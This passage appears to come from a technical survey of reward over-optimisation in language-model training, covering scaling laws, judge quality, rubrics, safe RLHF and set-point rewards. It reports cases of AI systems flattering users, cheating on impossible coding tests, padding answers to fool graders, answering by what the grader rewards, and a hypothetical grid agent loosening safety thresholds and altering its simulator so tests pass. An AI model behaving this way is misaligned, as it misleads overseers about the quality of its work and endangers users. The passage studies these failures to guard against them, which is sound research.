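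| Candidates $n$ | KL divergence | Score, normal errors only | Quality | Score, with the trick | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | −2.00 |

When the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates is chosen, the KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With the trick, quality peaks at around 70 candidates. By 1,000, the highest-scoring answer is worse on average than one picked at random, but its score is still rising. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the problem, because only 0.1% of them use the trick.

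### The measured curves

Tracing such a curve in practice requires the true reward at every point, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore let a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, play the part of the human. They used its judgements to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised against those. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fitted the results:

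$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is completely lost at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Under the second formula, for reinforcement learning, the gain is completely lost at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

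Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the true reward at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

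Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with $M$ comparisons, the highest achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Their proof treats the quality of each answer as an independent normal draw. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and even a learner that knew the quality of every answer could do no better than pick the best one, which is at most about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

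They tested the rule over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They also recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow like $\log M$. For the best of $n$ answers the divergence is about $\log n-1$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many candidate answers. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the rule is still untested on a policy in training.

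### A more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that a more accurate learned reward often doesn't produce a better policy. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used the verdicts to train other language models to write. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge served as the reference. At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the reference more often on human-written stories, but the judges that answered immediately produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched settings.

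These are the results for judges and writers with 4 billion parameters, in rating points awarded by the reference:

| Judge | Policy's peak rating | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, after judge training | 803 | 501 |
| Reasons first, before judge training | Below 803 | 542 |
| Answers immediately, after judge training | 961 | Not given here |

Training raised the reasoning judge's agreement with the reference from 60.0% to 83.2%, but the policy trained with that judge still finished below the one trained with the untrained judge. Agreement on human stories measures the judge's accuracy only on the kind of story it has data for, and the policy's own stories change as it learns.

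One weakness of this comparison is that the reference also answers immediately and learned to judge by the same method as the judges that did better, so it may share some of their preferences. A limited follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive. Interpreting the drop from 803 to 501 doesn't require comparing the two kinds of judge, but it does require trusting the reference.

### How models exploit the signals in use now

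Developers now train language models on several kinds of reward, often in combination. Each one relies on the judge in a different way.

| Signal | What it assumes about the judge | A typical exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models and user ratings | People's approval tracks quality, and the model predicts it for new answers | Flattery, favoured words |
| Automatic checks of mathematics and code | The checker accepts correct work and nothing else | Passing the test without doing the task |
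| Rubrics graded by a language model | The listed criteria cover what matters, and the grader applies them correctly | Long answers that mention every item |

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Before release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But the trial measured approval, so it couldn't expose a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt"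 slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction.

A much smaller bias can also spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with those words higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused model outputs as training data, so later models could learn the habit from them.

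**Automatic checks.** A program that compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs tests on code, isn't swayed by tone or flattery, but it can still accept wrong work. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into checkers for mathematics, code and calls to software tools. Search and simple reinforcement learning both exploited the bugs to earn high rewards for mostly incorrect work. The paper recommends attacking a checker with unusual inputs before training starts. Such a bug is easier to repair than a reward model's errors, because a developer who finds it can rewrite the rule.

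Models also cheat when the tests can't be passed honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% of the time when the prompt discouraged cheating. Both rates were lower than those of Anthropic's earlier models.

Some checkers include a language model, which adds another weak point. In training runs for the agent benchmark *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code until the language model judging them accepted wrong results. Adding a check on style fixed this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), which reports the o3 experiments described earlier, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues show a model that looked for what the grader would reward. When a user asked for a random odd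 number but a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

When no program can check an answer, developers increasingly write a list of criteria for each question, called a rubric, and have a language model grade the answer against it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the rubric grader preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise, less accurate and worse overall.

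The reason is how people write rubrics. Items that require an answer to mention something carried 90.2% of the weight, so adding another sentence could earn points and rarely lost any. A stock line telling the reader to consult a doctor satisfied even the safety items. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that He and colleagues had earlier seen models add long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader.

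In real training several biases act at once, which makes it hard to tell when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give a grader known biases so that researchers can see when the reward diverges from quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly remedies exploitation by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. This improved a stronger judge's scores on new questions by up to 3% on one medical benchmark and 7% on a research benchmark. Developers can also retrain reward models on new judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round gains less than the one before.

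### How much would a safe reward have to contain?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when an imperfect reward leads to something much worse than nuisances such as goblins and long answers. Its example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes improve the reward but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

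In their model, a designer has a true reward for each outcome but can give the agent only a proxy. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about.

The paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two levels. The higher level is that of a robot with random controls, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower level is that of a supremely capable robot with a random objective, which might make the world uninhabitable.

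The simplest version of the argument has outcomes that are either safe or unsafe. Each is safe with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the agent's environment makes each one attainable with probability $p$. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability $s$ (where $s$ is larger than $q$), the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac1p\left[s\log_2\frac sq+(1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-q}\right]$$

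bits of information about the true reward. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a billion is attainable and the designer will accept even odds of safety, the bracket is about 4 and the total is 4 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so that would take at least 4 billion comparisons.

The factor $1/p$ appears because the agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches something attainable, which is on average a billion places from the top. The designer can't know in advance where the agent will stop, so the ranking has to be good throughout. The general theorem gives a similar bound for true rewards between −1 and 1.

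For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The first figure seems too high for this purpose, because the bracket in the formula measures the information needed to find *some* safe outcome, which is only about 10 bits if one in 1,000 is safe. Information from any source also counts, including what a language model has learned about human preferences from ordinary text, so 4 billion bits may be easier to obtain than 4 billion comparisons.

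The independence assumption matters more. Under it, an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about similar outcomes, whereas reward models are meant to generalise from examples. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and $p$ becomes the chance that a *group* is attainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, the others probably are too. But a group could be as broad as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt". If the agent could reach such a group in half of all environments, $1/p$ would be 2 and the bound would fall to 8 bits. Whether the theorem describes a real danger depends largely on how broad the groups are, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

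Several kinds of system fall outside the result even if its assumptions hold:

- An agent under limited optimisation pressure. A third theorem shows that, under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of pressure do better than acting in ignorance. This matches the rise before the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves, but it doesn't tell the designer where to stop.
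- An agent whose reward the designer keeps correcting as its behaviour becomes visible.
- An agent judged by its actions, for example by how closely they imitate a person's. It gives up the chance to find solutions that people don't know.

Current language models are a borderline case of maximising a learned reward. Developers stop training early, keep the model near its starting point and then fix its parameters, so the deployed model isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might still behave as if it were maximising something.

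### A separate cost with a limit

Control engineers often handle dangers by setting limits on them instead of adding penalties to the objective, as in the constrained MDPs discussed earlier. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends this as a more direct way to specify behaviour. If the cost is 1 whenever an unwanted event happens and 0 otherwise, the limit is how often the designer will tolerate the event.

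Dai and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Their judges compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons trained a cost model. Comparisons alone don't determine where zero lies on the cost scale, so the labels were used to set it, with a positive cost meaning "harmful". Training then maximised the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost rose automatically when the policy exceeded the limit and fell when the policy was below it, so nobody had to set the trade-off between helpfulness and harm by hand.

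As with the delivery robot's energy budget, a limit on the average lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways:

| Answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for something dangerous | 5 | 2 |
| General information | 3 | −1 |
| Refusal | 1 | −3 |

With a limit of 0, the best policy gives the dangerous answer a third of the time and the general answer the rest of the time, for an average reward of 3.67. A limit of −1 removes the dangerous answer from the best policy, but the designer has to know to choose that limit.

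The cost model is also an estimate, so optimisation can exploit it too. Suppose one answer in ten is harmful, the cost model misses one harmful answer in 20, and harmful answers score two standard deviations higher for helpfulness. Among answers that pass the cost check, 0.55% are harmful. If the developer samples 100 answers and keeps the most helpful one that passes, that answer is harmful about 15% of the time. The cost check still helps a great deal, since the selected answer would usually be harmful without it. But the cost model's error rate on random answers is a poor guide to how often the selected answer is harmful.

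### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

The regulator's cost is lowest when the deviation is zero, so it cannot be reduced further once the system reaches that point. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, for example, heating the room to 30 increases the cost. Most learned rewards have no such limit, but a designer could add one by capping the reward or by penalising scores on both sides of a set point.

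In the example with the trick answers, suppose the developer keeps the first answer that scores at least 2 instead of the highest-scoring one. Finding such an answer takes about 13 samples on average, and only 1.3% of the kept answers use the trick. The kept answers have an average quality of 1.28, while keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ answers gives 1.43 at the best choice of $n$ and −2 when $n$ is 10,000. With the fixed target, more computing power no longer makes the result worse. But this works only if ordinary answers can reach the target. If the developer requires a score of 6, ordinary answers almost never qualify, and about 99% of the kept answers use the trick.

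Penalising scores above the target of 2, as well as those below it, would rule out the trick, which scores 10. A policy in training might eventually learn a version of the trick that scores exactly 2, but it would have less incentive to do so if honest answers already score 2.

Language models don't reliably keep to a target they are given. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and co-authors, 2025) tested models in long text simulations where they had to keep a quantity near a set point or balance several objectives. The models often did well at first, then began increasing one quantity without limit and rarely recovered. They had been trained on other rewards, so the tests don't show what training on set-point rewards would produce.

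Nick Bostrom makes an older objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made them, so it may go on counting and checking forever. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if a room is at 20 degrees and 0 otherwise. It starts with a 10% chance of being wrong, and each check halves that chance. The first check adds 0.05 to its expected reward and the tenth adds about 0.0001, but every check adds something. An agent that maximises its expected reward will add sensors, backup heaters and guards for the heaters for as long as it can, because the target limits the temperature but not the effort spent on making sure of it.

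In the cost tradition, the $u^2$ term addresses this by penalising effort. If each check adds a penalty of 0.001, the agent stops after six, because a seventh would reduce the risk by less than the penalty. But a penalty on effort covers only the resources the designer thought to include. An agent penalised for using electricity but not for taking up other people's time will save electricity and waste people's time.

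A designer could also declare 99% certainty good enough. The agent is then indifferent among all plans that meet this threshold, including those that do more than necessary, and may choose among them by a rule that has nothing to do with what people want. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers this case because it allows the proxy to give many outcomes the same score. A cap therefore needs a rule for breaking ties, such as preferring the plan closest to what the system would have done anyway. Keeping the first adequate answer worked in the example because it chose among acceptable answers with the same relative frequencies as the original model.
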